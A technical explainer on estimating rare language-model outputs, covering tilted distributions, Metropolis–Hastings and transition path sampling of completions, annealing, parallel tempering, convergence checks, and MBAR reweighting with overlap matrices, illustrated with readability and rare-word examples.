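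How fast $M$ grows with the tilt depends on whether the quantity has an upper limit. For a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M$ is about half the size of the tilt parameter. A tilt of λ = −1,000 pushes nearly all the probability into the top hundredth of the range, yet $M$ is only 500, and a few tens of thousands of samples represent the tilted distribution well. Iyer and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows only as a power of the tilt for bounded quantities whose probability falls off smoothly near the maximum. They find that this number grows faster than any power for unbounded quantities such as a normal variable. For a normal variable measured in standard deviations, $M$ is $e^{\lambda^2}$, which is about 8,000 for a shift of three standard deviations and 70 billion for a shift of five.

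The bounded case applies to language models because any observable on texts of limited length has some maximum, and Dorman and colleagues also capped their readability score at 15. But the favourable result for this case depends on ordinary samples landing close to the maximum. For the bounded quantities in the theorem, $M$ is proportional to one over the base probability of being within 1/|λ| of the maximum. If the base model gets that close once in ten billion completions, a tilt strong enough to concentrate there requires well over ten billion samples. The even spread is easy to tilt because its highest values are not rare. When the sample is too small, the completion with the largest value takes most of the weight, and the weighted sample reflects little else.

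$M$ can also overstate the difficulty. In the 100-token example at λ = −2.40 it is about 10²⁶, because texts with around 55 rare words dominate the average of the squared weights. The tilted distribution almost never produces such texts, so missing them does little harm. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a less pessimistic estimate: roughly $e^{D}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate reweighting, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the distribution that supplied the samples. With the divergence of 14.4 from the table, that is about 1.9 million samples.

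That figure is below 4.1 million, yet reweighting a run of 4.1 million usually failed, because the threshold is only approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the fuller version of the theorem, in which the required margin above or below $e^{D}$ depends on how much the logarithm of the probability ratio varies. In the toy model this logarithm has a standard deviation of about 7.2, or a factor of about 1,300, so the threshold is a broad band that still includes 4.1 million.

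Longer texts make reweighting much harder. In the toy model, each token adds about 0.144 to the divergence, so doubling the length to 200 tokens at the same tilt doubles the divergence and squares $e^D$, which rises from 1.9 million to about 3.5 trillion. Atomic simulations have the same problem. *The inefficiency of re-weighted sampling and the curse of system size* concludes that a promising method based on reweighted samples is bound to fail as the simulated system grows. To study a strong tilt on texts of realistic length, an analyst has to draw completions directly from the tilted distribution.

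## How does an annealing schedule fill the tails?

A language model can't sample from a tilted distribution one token at a time, because the right probability for each token depends on every way the text might continue. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *QUEST*, where they wanted to sample translations according to a quality score defined only for whole sentences. Their solution, which Dorman and colleagues also use, is to start with a finished text and revise it repeatedly, under a rule that makes each text appear as often as the target distribution requires.

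### Markov chains and the Metropolis–Hastings rule

The resulting sequence of texts is a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the state just before it. Here each state is a complete text, which the next step either replaces or keeps. Under mild conditions, the share of time the chain spends at each text settles to fixed proportions, called its stationary distribution, whatever the starting text. These conditions are that the chain can get from any text to any other in some number of steps (irreducibility) and that it does not return to the same texts in a fixed cycle (aperiodicity).

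The Metropolis–Hastings rule builds a chain whose stationary distribution is any target we choose. Metropolis and four colleagues published the original version in 1953, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. From the current text $x$, the program proposes a new text $y$ with some probability $q(y\mid x)$. If $\pi$ is the target distribution, it accepts the proposed edit with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(y)\,q(x\mid y)}{\pi(x)\,q(y\mid x)}\right).$$

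If the sampler rejects the proposed text, it keeps the current text $x$ and records it again. These repeats matter because the number of times a text appears in the record represents its probability.

Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and B is three times as probable as A under the target. If the program proposes each from the other equally often, it always accepts a move from A to B and accepts the reverse move one time in three. Once the chain spends a quarter of its time at A and three quarters at B, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, since 1/4 × 1 = 3/4 × 1/3, so the proportions stay constant. This equality is called detailed balance. If the program proposed B from A twice as often as A from B, the $q$ terms would compensate by doubling the probability of accepting a move from B to A, from 1/3 to 2/3.

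The rule depends on the target only through the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi(x)$, so the unknown normaliser $Z(\lambda)$ cancels. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses the same cancellation to sample texts that obey a formal grammar, where the normaliser is a sum over every sentence the grammar allows.

The rule guarantees the right proportions only in the long run. Successive texts also resemble one another, so a thousand steps of a chain carry less information than a thousand independent completions.

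### Transition path sampling

To propose edits, Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, for which they cite a 2002 review by Bolhuis, Chandler, Dellago and Geissler. Chemists use this method to study how molecules move from one stable arrangement to another, which happens so rarely that a simulation can run for a very long time without producing a transition. The method therefore starts from one recorded path, keeps part of it, simulates the rest again, and uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to accept the new path. A completion can take the place of the molecular path because a language model also generates text in random steps, each depending on the steps before it.

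For text, one step goes as follows:

1. Choose a cut at random in the current completion.
2. Keep everything before the cut.
3. Let the base model write a new ending after it.
4. Compute φ for the new text.
5. Accept the new text with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\varphi_{\text{new}}-\varphi_{\text{old}})})$, and otherwise keep the old one.

In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues work through an example with the prompt "The sky is" and a tilt toward difficult text. The example starts from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which has a readability score of −3.86. The model rewrites the ending as "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling.", which scores 2.26, so the program accepts it with probability 1. The next proposed edit changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and lowers the score to 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, but the program draws a random number between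 0 and 1, gets 0.94, and rejects the edit. If the two texts have the same number of tokens, these numbers imply a weak tilt of about λ = −0.1. At λ = −1, the acceptance probability would be 0.26.

The program rewrites the whole ending instead of changing a single word. Faria and colleagues argued that one-token edits, which earlier samplers had used, make plausible text very hard to reach. Changing "dog" to "giraffes" in the middle of a sentence usually spoils the grammar until several other words change too, and the chain would have to pass through the broken versions. A model that rewrites the ending produces coherent text in one step.

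The openings of texts change slowly, which Dorman and colleagues list as a drawback of the method. In a 100-token completion, only about one proposed edit in ten reaches back as far as the tenth token. Such an edit also discards nearly everything that gave the old text its extreme score, so the program will probably reject it. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a gentler option for diffusion models, which generate a molecular structure by removing noise in many small steps. It keeps the first part of the denoising path and slightly perturbs the random numbers behind the rest, so the new path stays close to the old one. An ordinary language model can't be perturbed slightly in this way, although cutting the text near its end also keeps the edit small.

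### Why the model's own probabilities cancel

The acceptance rule in step 5 contains no probabilities from the language model, even though the tilted distribution depends on them. To see why, write the old text as $(a,b)$ and the new one as $(a,b')$, where $a$ is the part before the cut. Their lengths are $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$. Under the tilted distribution, the ratio of their probabilities is

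$$\frac{p_\lambda(a,b')}{p_\lambda(a,b)}=e^{-\lambda(\varphi_{\text{new}}-\varphi_{\text{old}})}\,\frac{p(a)\,p(b'\mid a)}{p(a)\,p(b\mid a)}.$$

To propose the new text, the program has to choose this cut, with probability $1/L_{\text{old}}$, and the model has to write $b'$, with probability $p(b'\mid a)$. To propose the reverse edit, the program has to choose the same cut in the new text, with probability $1/L_{\text{new}}$, and the model has to write $b$. The other half of the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is therefore

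$$\frac{q(\text{old}\mid\text{new})}{q(\text{new}\mid\text{old})}=\frac{p(b\mid a)/L_{\text{new}}}{p(b'\mid a)/L_{\text{old}}}.$$

When we multiply the two, $p(a)$, $p(b\mid a)$ and $p(b'\mid a)$ all cancel, which leaves an acceptance probability of

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{-\lambda(\varphi_{\text{new}}-\varphi_{\text{old}})}\,\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

The base model already proposes probable endings more often than improbable ones, so the acceptance rule only has to add the tilt. When λ = 0 and the texts have equal length, the program accepts every edit, and the chain moves among ordinary completions.

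The length factor corrects for the chance of choosing a particular cut, which is 1/50 in a 50-token text and 1/100 in a 100-token text. Without the correction, the chain would visit texts too often in proportion to their length, so 100-token texts would be twice as common as they should be relative to 50-token ones. Dorman and colleagues made every completion 100 tokens long, so the factor is always 1 and they leave it out of their pseudocode.

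Another way to handle varying lengths is to choose the cut from a fixed range, up to the maximum length allowed, and leave the text unchanged if the cut falls after its end. Any given cut then has the same chance for both texts, so no factor is needed. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adopted this method in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* after finding that earlier power sampling programs, including Karan and Du's, mishandled texts that end early. In those programs, a new ending could not run past the end of the current text, so an edit could shorten a text but never lengthen it, and the chain drifted toward short texts over time.

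Theodoropoulos and colleagues show the effect in a model whose texts have at most two tokens. Each token is equally likely to be a letter or an end marker, and the target is the square of the base distribution. They measure error as the largest difference between the chain's and the target's probabilities for any set of texts. With the one-way rule, the error settles at 0.5 however long the chain runs. When every rewrite can use the full length, the error falls below 0.01 after ten steps.

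Dorman and colleagues' pseudocode has a smaller flaw of this kind. The earliest cut comes after the first token of the completion, so that token never changes, and the chain can't reach completions that begin differently. This hardly matters for a prompt that ends in "rhinoc", since the next token is almost certain to be "eros". For a prompt that leaves the first word open, the method should also allow a cut before the first token, as Faria and colleagues' method does.

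Because of the cancellation, an analyst needs only a model's completions, not its weights or token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues point out that researchers could therefore study commercial models through their ordinary programming interfaces. But the interface must be able to continue a partial text with the same probabilities the model would have had if it had written that text itself. A chat service that starts a fresh reply to every message would not work. The analyst also has to cut the text between tokens, because a model may give different probabilities to the same letters when they are split differently.

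The cancellation fails if the new endings come from anything other than the base model at temperature 1. Karan and Du generated the endings with the model at a low temperature, so their acceptance rule had to include the model's token probabilities. An analyst also needs those probabilities when φ is the log-probability.

### Strengthening the tilt in stages

Ignoring the length factor, every version of the rule accepts an edit that moves φ in the favoured direction. A stronger tilt makes the chain less likely to accept a move the other way. In the 100-token example, where φ is the number of rare words, an edit that lowers the count from 8 to 6 has an acceptance probability of $2^{-2}$ = 0.25 when $e^{-\lambda}$ = 2, and $11^{-2}$, or about 0.008, when $e^{-\lambda}$ = 11. For an edit that lowers the count from 8 to 4, the probabilities are 1 in 16 and 1 in 14,641.

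A chain gets from one kind of extreme text to another through these falls. Suppose a model can write two kinds of very difficult story, one full of long words and one that repeats itself endlessly, and that the stories between them are easier to read. A chain that runs at full strength from an ordinary story moves toward whichever kind its first φ-raising edits happen to lead to. To reach the other kind, it would have to accept several falls in φ, which it almost never does, so its samples contain only one kind of story even if the other is far more probable.

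Annealing avoids this bad start. The program begins with a weak tilt, runs the chain for a fixed number of steps, strengthens the tilt a little, and continues from the last text. At the weak tilt the chain can still move between the two kinds of story, so by the end of the stage its chance of being at each kind should be roughly right. Neighbouring tilts have similar distributions, so the last text of one stage is a much better starting point for the next than a fresh completion.

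In pseudocode, with the length factor included, the procedure is:

```
x = a completion written by the base model
for λ in λ1, λ2, ..., λK:              (same sign, growing in size)
    repeat N times:
        choose a cut at random in x
        y = x up to the cut + a new ending from the base model
        A = min(1, exp(-λ(φ(y) - φ(x))) × length(x) / length(y))
        draw u uniformly between 0 and 1
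        if u ≤ A, set x = y
        record λ, x and φ(x)
```

The text $x$ carries over from one tilt to the next. A run with negative tilts goes to the high tail, and a separate run with positive tilts goes to the low tail. Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts in each direction. On average, a proposed edit rewrites half of the completion, so it requires about half as many tokens as a direct sample.

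An analyst who cares about only one strong tilt can throw away the texts from the earlier stages. But filling a whole tail takes several tilts, and the method that recovers the model's own probabilities requires the samples from all of them.

Strengthening the bias gradually was already common in molecular work. *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events* (2015) describes how transition path sampling reaches the rarest paths through intermediate tilts, or through a series of windows that confine the paths step by step. Mair, Rose and Garrahan, three of the five people who ran the story-model experiments, had also used the method to train groups of neural networks. In *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (2022), they adapted the schedule during the run to converge faster.

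Annealing also has drawbacks. The stages of a run must be computed in order rather than in parallel, though a program can run many separate chains at once. Samples from neighbouring stages are also somewhat correlated because they come from the same chain.

Annealing improves the starting point but doesn't make the chain move any faster at the strongest tilt. In the 100-token example, a settled chain accepts about 74% of proposed edits when $e^{-\lambda}$ = 2 and about 12% when it is 11. At the stronger tilt, nearly three quarters of the accepted edits rewrite only a final stretch that had no rare words in it, so the rare words seldom change. If the balance between two kinds of text shifts at a tilt where the chain can hardly move, the chain keeps the old balance for a long time. Karan and Du warn that the number of steps a chain needs can grow exponentially in bad cases, and that long texts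 make this worse.

### Checking that a chain has settled

The rule gives correct proportions only once the chain's samples no longer depend on where it started. Analysts therefore discard the initial samples, called the burn-in. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain. No fixed percentage can be right for every tilt, because slower chains need a longer burn-in, so they also tested whether the remaining samples had converged.

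Their test, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares several independent chains run at the same tilt. If all of them have settled into the same distribution, their averages of φ should nearly agree. Let $W$ be the average variance of φ within a chain, $V$ the variance of the chains' averages, and $n$ the number of samples per chain. The statistic is

$$\mathrm{GR}=\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{V}{W}.$$

The statistic approaches 1 as long chains come to agree. Dorman and colleagues kept the samples for a tilt only if the statistic was below 1.1. In the 100-token example at λ = −2.40, the variance within a settled chain is 9. Three long chains with average counts of 9.5, 10 and 10.5 would give a statistic of about 1.03 and pass. If the averages were 9, 10 and 11, the statistic would be 1.11 and the analyst would discard the samples for that tilt. The slides show a typical pattern along a schedule, with values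 of 1.001, 1.005 and 1.009 at the earlier tilts and 1.14 at the last, which fails.

Many statistical programs report the square root of this ratio. A threshold of 1.1 on the ratio corresponds to about 1.05 on the square root, so it is stricter than a threshold of 1.1 in those programs.

The statistic detects chains that are stuck in different places, since their averages then differ by more than the variation within each chain can explain, but it can't detect that all the chains have missed the same region. This is a danger with annealing because every chain starts from an ordinary completion and follows the same schedule. If a family of difficult stories is hard to reach from ordinary ones, the chains' averages may agree even though none of the chains has found it. The test also uses only φ. One chain might hold stories with long words and another repetitive stories, and they would pass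 if both averaged 12 for readability with a similar spread.

### Parallel tempering

An annealed chain moves through the tilts once, from weak to strong, so if it gets stuck at a strong tilt, it can't return to a weaker one. Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, runs one chain at each tilt at the same time and occasionally proposes swapping the texts of two chains. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) traces the method to work by Swendsen and Wang in 1986, Geyer in 1991, and Hukushima and Nemoto in 1996. Swaps can move a stuck text down to a weak tilt, where it changes easily, and move a newly found text up to replace it.

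The swap follows the same Metropolis–Hastings rule, applied to the pair of chains. If the chain at tilt $\lambda_i$ holds text $x_i$ and the chain at $\lambda_j$ holds $x_j$, the program accepts the swap with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)(\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j))}\right).$$

The base probabilities cancel again because the same two texts are present before and after the swap. The normalisers also cancel. Suppose two chains from the 100-token example have $e^{-\lambda}$ equal to 2 and 11. If the weakly tilted chain's text has 8 rare words and the strongly tilted chain's has 6, the program always swaps them. If the counts are reversed, it swaps them with probability $(2/11)^2$, or about 3%. For chains at 8 and 11, which are closer together, that probability is $(8/11)^2$, or about 53%.

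Dorman and colleagues recommend parallel tempering because their chains with a strong tilt toward difficult text often got stuck in highly repetitive stories. They did not use the method in their own experiments.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues have since tried it on language models, to get better answers rather than to estimate rare events. Their chains sampled from the base distribution raised to different powers, which tilts it by log-probability. With an eight-billion-parameter model, swapping raised the share of correct answers from 86.0% to 88.0% on MATH500, from 57.6% to 60.1% on the science questions of GPQA, and from 76.7% to 78.3% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, compared with the same number of chains run without swaps using the same amount of computation. The AIME gain is about one problem out of 60. A single chain given the same amount of computation also did worse than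 the swapping chains, scoring 85.6%, 59.1% and 75.3%.

The improvements are small, but they appear on every benchmark and for both models. Like Karan and Du's accuracy figures, they are only indirect evidence that the chains reached their target distributions. The program also chose its final answer differently in the two arrangements. With swaps, it returned the text held by the chain with the highest power, and without them, it returned the most probable text from any chain.

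Swapping took only about 0.1% of the running time in these experiments, because the program had already computed the numbers that the swap rule needs. Running the chains side by side adds more overhead, and four chains needed 3.7 times as much memory as one.

Spacing the tilts too far apart makes neighbouring chains rarely swap, which splits the chains into isolated groups, while spacing them too closely wastes computation on nearly identical distributions. Theodoropoulos and colleagues got their best results by adjusting the powers until every neighbouring pair swapped about equally often. Powers in a constant ratio were second best, and evenly spaced or randomly chosen powers helped little. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, random spacing lowered the score.

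## How are the model's own probabilities recovered from biased samples?

An annealing schedule produces many completions at each tilt, and rare texts are far more common among them than they are under the base model. Importance sampling recovers the base model's probabilities by giving less weight to texts the tilt favoured more strongly. The tilt's effect on any one text is simple to undo, but the calculation also needs the normalisers $Z(\lambda)$. The Markov chains did not need these, so the analyst still has to estimate them from the samples.

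### Importance sampling

Suppose we want the base model's average of some function $f$ of a completion. If $f$ is 1 for texts in a rare event and 0 for all others, this average is the probability of the event. When the texts come from a proposal distribution $p^*$ instead of the base distribution $p$, we can multiply and divide by $p^*$:

$$\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}\,p^*(x).$$

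The right-hand side is an average over the proposal distribution. The ratio $w(x)=p(x)/p^*(x)$ is the importance weight, and with $n$ texts drawn from $p^*$ the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i).$$

A text that the proposal distribution produces a thousand times more often than the model does therefore counts as a thousandth of a text. The estimate has no statistical bias as long as $p^*(x)$ is positive wherever $f(x)\,p(x)$ is not zero. If the proposal distribution can't produce some of the texts in the event, reweighting the others can't make up for them. A tilted distribution always meets the positivity condition.

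For a tilted distribution, the base probability cancels from the weight and leaves

$$w(x)=Z(\lambda)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}.$$

In the 100-token example at λ = −2.40, where $Z(\lambda)$ is about 13,800 and $e^{-\lambda}$ is 11, a text with exactly ten rare words has a weight of $13{,}800/11^{10}$, or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. The tilted model writes such texts with probability 0.132. Multiplying the two gives 7.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is the base model's probability of writing such a text. Estimating the chance of ten or more rare words with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 540 independent texts from the tilted model, compared with 1.3 billion from the base model.

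Even so, most of the tilted texts contribute little, because nearly all of the event's base probability belongs to texts with exactly ten rare words, and these make up only 13% of the tilted samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this waste increases as an event becomes rarer. The paper studies systems that Gaussian noise pushes across a threshold. The standard tilt for these systems re-centres the noise on the most probable way of crossing. Only samples that land just past the threshold have weights large enough to matter, and the fraction that land there shrinks as the event becomes rarer, so the relative error at a fixed sample size grows without limit.

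The formula implies that the number of samples needed grows very slowly as the event gets rarer. It rises roughly with the square root of $\log(1/P)$ for an event of probability $P$, so an event at 10⁻¹⁴ needs only about 1.4 times as many samples as one at 10⁻⁷. The proof covers smooth problems with a single most probable route to the event, and nobody has shown that text behaves the same way.

### Why one tilt is not enough

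The estimate from 540 texts used the exact value of $Z(\lambda)$, which we know only because the tokens in the example are independent. For a real model, the analyst has to estimate it. One way is to set $f$ equal to 1 for every text. The base model's average of 1 is 1, so the weights must also average 1 over the tilted distribution, which gives

$$\frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}=\langle e^{\lambda\varphi}\rangle_\lambda.$$

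In the example, the right-hand side is the average of $11^{-\varphi}$. A text with no rare words contributes 1 to this average and a text with ten contributes about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the result depends almost entirely on texts with very few rare words. The tilted model produces a text with no rare words only about once in 38,000 draws. Estimating $Z(\lambda)$ to within 10% takes about 550,000 independent tilted texts, a thousand times as many as were needed to estimate the tail probability when $Z(\lambda)$ was known. In a smaller sample, texts with very few rare words are usually missing or underrepresented. The estimate of $1/Z(\lambda)$ is then too small, so the estimates of $Z(\lambda)$ and every tail probability calculated from it are too large.

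A strong tilt also gives poor estimates of the base model's ordinary behaviour. The base model writes no rare words in 37% of its texts, but a sample of 10,000 texts from the tilted model has a 77% chance of containing none of this kind, which makes the estimate zero. If the sample contains one, its weight of 13,800 makes the estimate 1.38, which is impossible for a probability.

Statisticians measure this kind of loss by the effective sample size,

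$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single text holds nearly all the weight. At λ = −2.40, a million tilted texts have an effective sample size of about 180 for the base model's ordinary averages. A low value here doesn't mean that the sample is poor for every purpose, since the same texts measure the chance of ten rare words very well.

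Texts much further out in the tail have small weights but rarely appear. At this tilt, only about nine texts in a million have exactly 25 rare words, so the analyst has to combine samples from several tilts.

### Pooling samples from several tilts

The standard way to combine the tilts is umbrella sampling, which Dorman and colleagues trace to a 1977 paper by Torrie and Valleau. As Shirts (2017) explains in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, the method treats all the samples as draws from a single mixture and calculates how often that mixture would produce each one.

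Suppose there are $N_k$ texts from tilt $\lambda_k$ and $N$ texts altogether. A text picked from the pot at random came from tilt $\lambda_k$ with probability $N_k/N$, so the mixture distribution is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,p_{\lambda_k}(x)=p(x)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k\varphi(x)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}.$$

Every tilted distribution contains the same factor $p(x)$, which we can take outside the sum. It then cancels from the weight:

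$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}=\frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k\varphi(x)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}}.$$

The analyst can compute this weight from the text's score, the tilts, the sample counts and the normalisers, without knowing the model's token probabilities. The weight doesn't depend on which tilt produced the text, so a story scoring 9 has the same weight whether it came from a weak tilt or a strong one. Shirts remarks that one could forget the origin of every sample and still get the same answer.

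Adding ordinary completions to the pool, as samples with λ = 0 and $Z(0)=1$, limits how large the weights can get. If $N_0$ of the $N$ texts come from the base model, the sum in the denominator is at least $N_0/N$, so no weight can exceed $N/N_0$. In the 100-token example, suppose the pool has equal numbers of texts from the base model and from the tilts −0.70, −1.65 and −2.40. A text without rare words then has a weight of 2.9, compared with 13,800 when all the texts came from the strongest tilt. Dorman and colleagues added 200,000 ordinary completions to the millions from their chains, which caps the weights at about 35.

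Each tilt's share of the mixture should be proportional to its number of samples, $N_k$. The formula for the weights in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (Shirts and Chodera, 2008) multiplies each distribution by $N_k$. Dorman and colleagues print the share as $N_k^{-1}$, which must be a slip. If one tilt had 10,000 samples and another had 1,000, inverse shares would give 91% of the mixture to the smaller group. Averaging each tilt's samples separately and then combining the averages in those shares would still approach the right answer with enough samples, but it would waste most of the information in the larger group. The slip probably didn't affect the published results, because Dorman and colleagues' formula for overlap uses $N_k$ and their calculations used pymbar, the software package that implements Shirts and Chodera's method.

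### Solving for the normalisers

The weights still contain the unknown $Z(\lambda_k)$. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera introduced in their 2008 paper, estimates all of them together from the pooled samples. Each normaliser is an average over the base model, $Z(\lambda_j)=\langle e^{-\lambda_j\varphi}\rangle$, so we can estimate it by importance sampling like any other average. Putting $f=e^{-\lambda_j\varphi}$ into the estimator, with the mixture weights, gives

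$$Z(\lambda_j)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{-\lambda_j\varphi(x_n)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}N_k\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k\varphi(x_n)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}}.$$

Each tilt has one such equation, and the unknown normalisers appear on both sides. A program can solve the equations by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess, such as 1 for every normaliser, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the next guess, and stops when the values no longer change. Shirts and Chodera state that this converges from any starting point. They also describe a faster method, Newton–Raphson, but use substitution when it becomes unstable, as it sometimes does.

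The equations determine only the ratios between normalisers. If we double every $Z$, both sides double and the equations still hold, so $K$ equations give only $K-1$ independent conditions. The missing condition is $Z(0)=1$, which holds because the base model's probabilities add up to one. If none of the pooled samples were drawn directly from the base model, the program can solve for the other tilts first, then compute the right-hand side for λ = 0 and divide all the normalisers by the result.

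Once the normalisers are known, the estimated probability of any range of scores is the sum of the weights of the texts in that range, divided by $N$. The same weights give averages of other properties under the base model, such as the average number of repeated words in stories scoring above 12. The analyst doesn't have to sort the samples into bins until the end, if at all. Earlier methods built histograms and then combined them, which introduces a statistical bias that depends on bin width.

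Shirts and Chodera tried the method on measurements of a DNA hairpin, a short strand folded back on itself, which other researchers had pulled apart in 16 runs, each at a different constant force. A constant force tilts the distribution of the molecule's length exponentially, just as λ tilts the distribution of φ, so the two problems have the same mathematical form. They estimated the length distribution under one of the forces. For lengths that the molecule rarely took at that force, combining all 16 runs made the error bars more than ten times smaller than using only the run at that force.

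According to Shirts and Chodera, no known estimator has a smaller variance than MBAR in the limit of large samples. This result assumes that the samples are uncorrelated and follow their target distributions, which is only approximately true of samples from a Markov chain.

### Overlap between neighbouring tilts

MBAR estimates the ratio of two normalisers from texts that both tilts could plausibly have produced. Suppose no other tilt produces texts with scores in the range that tilt $\lambda_j$ reaches. For each text from $\lambda_j$, the inner sum in the equation then has only one non-negligible term, $N_j e^{-\lambda_j\varphi}/Z(\lambda_j)$, so the text contributes $Z(\lambda_j)/N_j$. The $N_j$ texts together contribute $Z(\lambda_j)$, and the equation reduces to $Z(\lambda_j)=Z(\lambda_j)$, which any value satisfies.

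In practice the overlap is rarely zero, so the solver still returns a number, but a few extreme texts may determine it. The result can be badly wrong and still look normal, because the relative probabilities of different scores are right within each group of tilts. Both parts of the reconstructed histogram have the correct shape, and only their relative height is wrong. The whole tail beyond the gap may be too high or too low by a factor of a thousand, and the same error affects stronger tilts, however well they overlap with one another.

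The overlap matrix shows where such gaps are. For tilts $i$ and $j$, its entry is

$$O_{ij}=\sum_x p_{\lambda_j}(x)\,\frac{N_i\,p_{\lambda_i}(x)}{\sum_k N_k\,p_{\lambda_k}(x)}.$$

In words, take a text from tilt $j$, hide its origin, and ask how probable it is that a text like this in the pot came from tilt $i$. The entry is the average answer. For equal numbers of texts from the base model and two of the tilts in the 100-token example, the matrix is:

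| | λ = 0 | λ = −1.65 | λ = −2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| λ = −1.65 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| λ = −2.40 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

The base model and the strongest tilt hardly overlap, but each overlaps well with the tilt between them. This is enough according to *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020), a guide for chemists who simulate changes to molecules, which recommends that every entry next to the diagonal of the overlap matrix be at least 0.03. Dorman and colleagues use the same cutoff, which they take from *Guidelines for the analysis of free energy calculations* (Klimovich, Shirts and Mobley, 2015).

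The 0.03 rule comes from experience, as *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* acknowledges, and nothing abrupt happens at that value. For two tilts with $n$ independent texts each and an overlap of $O$, Shirts and Chodera's error formula reduces to a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{O}-2\right)}$$

for the logarithm of the ratio of the normalisers. (Identical tilts have an overlap of 1/2, and the error is then zero.) At the threshold of 0.03, it takes about 3,100 texts from each tilt to know the ratio to within 10%.

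Without the middle tilt in the example, the overlap between the base model and λ = −2.40 is 0.018, which fails the rule. But about 5,300 texts from each would still give 10% precision, compared with 550,000 from the tilted model alone. Including the middle tilt would reduce the total from 10,600 texts to about 2,600, with 850 from each of the three models.

Pairing the base model directly with λ = −3.21 reduces the overlap to about 0.00013 and raises the number of texts required to nearly 800,000 from each. In a run with 10,000 texts from each, we would expect less than one base text with seven or more rare words, and less than one tilted text with six or fewer. The two samples would barely overlap, so the solver would have almost no data for calculating their relative heights.

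Chemists put intermediate states into their simulations for the same reason. *Binding Free Energies without Alchemy* (2026) explains that the separated and bound states of a protein and a drug molecule share so few configurations that calculations usually go through many artificial states in between. For language models, Dorman and colleagues suggest using the overlap matrix to find pairs of neighboring tilts with little overlap, then running extra chains at tilts between them and keeping the existing samples. They expect that some models will need especially closely spaced tilts where a small change in λ shifts the distribution a lot.

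An unusually large error estimate can also be a sign of poor overlap. In *Challenges in the use of atomistic simulations to predict solubilities*, MBAR gave an uncertainty of 3 for the logarithm of a ratio of normalisers, or a factor of about 20 in the ratio itself, and the paper identifies poor overlap as the likely cause. Thermodynamic integration, another method, gave an uncertainty of 0.005 for the same quantity. The paper regards that precision as an artefact, because the method's error formula doesn't show whether the simulation has explored enough configurations.

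The overlap matrix varies between runs because the analyst has to estimate it from the same samples. In *Alchemical Free Energy Estimators and Molecular Dynamics Engines*, all but one of the calculations met the 0.03 rule when the matrices were averaged over repeated runs, but more failed in individual runs. For tilted distributions, the matrix also depends only on φ, because texts with the same score have the same ratio of probabilities under any two tilts. Like the Gelman–Rubin test, it can therefore give a good result even when the samples have no kind of story in common.

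### How uncertain is the estimate?

Successive texts in a Markov chain resemble one another, and Shirts and Chodera measure the resulting loss of information by the statistical inefficiency,

$$g=1+2\tau,$$

where τ is the sum of the correlations between the observable at one step and at each later step, with a small correction for the length of the chain. For estimating the average of the observable, $N$ correlated samples are worth about $N/g$ independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.98 and declines by the same factor with each further step, $g$ is 99, so 36,000 steps are worth about 360 independent texts. This loss comes on top of the loss from unequal weights.

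MBAR still converges to the right answer as the chains grow longer when samples are correlated, but the usual error formula is no longer valid because it treats every sample as independent. Shirts and Chodera warn that the true uncertainty may be far larger than the formula gives. They suggest thinning each chain by keeping about one sample in every $g$. They recommend calculating $g$ for several observables and using the largest value, because some observables can decorrelate more slowly than others in the same chain.

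Dorman and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, a general method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They treat each whole chain, with all its tilts, as a single unit. Given $M$ chains, the procedure is:

1. Draw $M$ chains at random from the set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Discard the burn-in and repeat the Gelman–Rubin test on this new set.
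3. Solve the MBAR equations again and recompute the histogram.
4. Repeat the first three steps 100 times.
5. For each bin, cut off the most extreme estimates at both ends to leave a 96% confidence interval.

Whole chains are independent of one another, so resampling them requires no estimate of $g$. It also accounts for the correlation between successive tilts in the same annealing run. Resampling individual texts would treat near-copies as separate evidence and make the intervals much too narrow.

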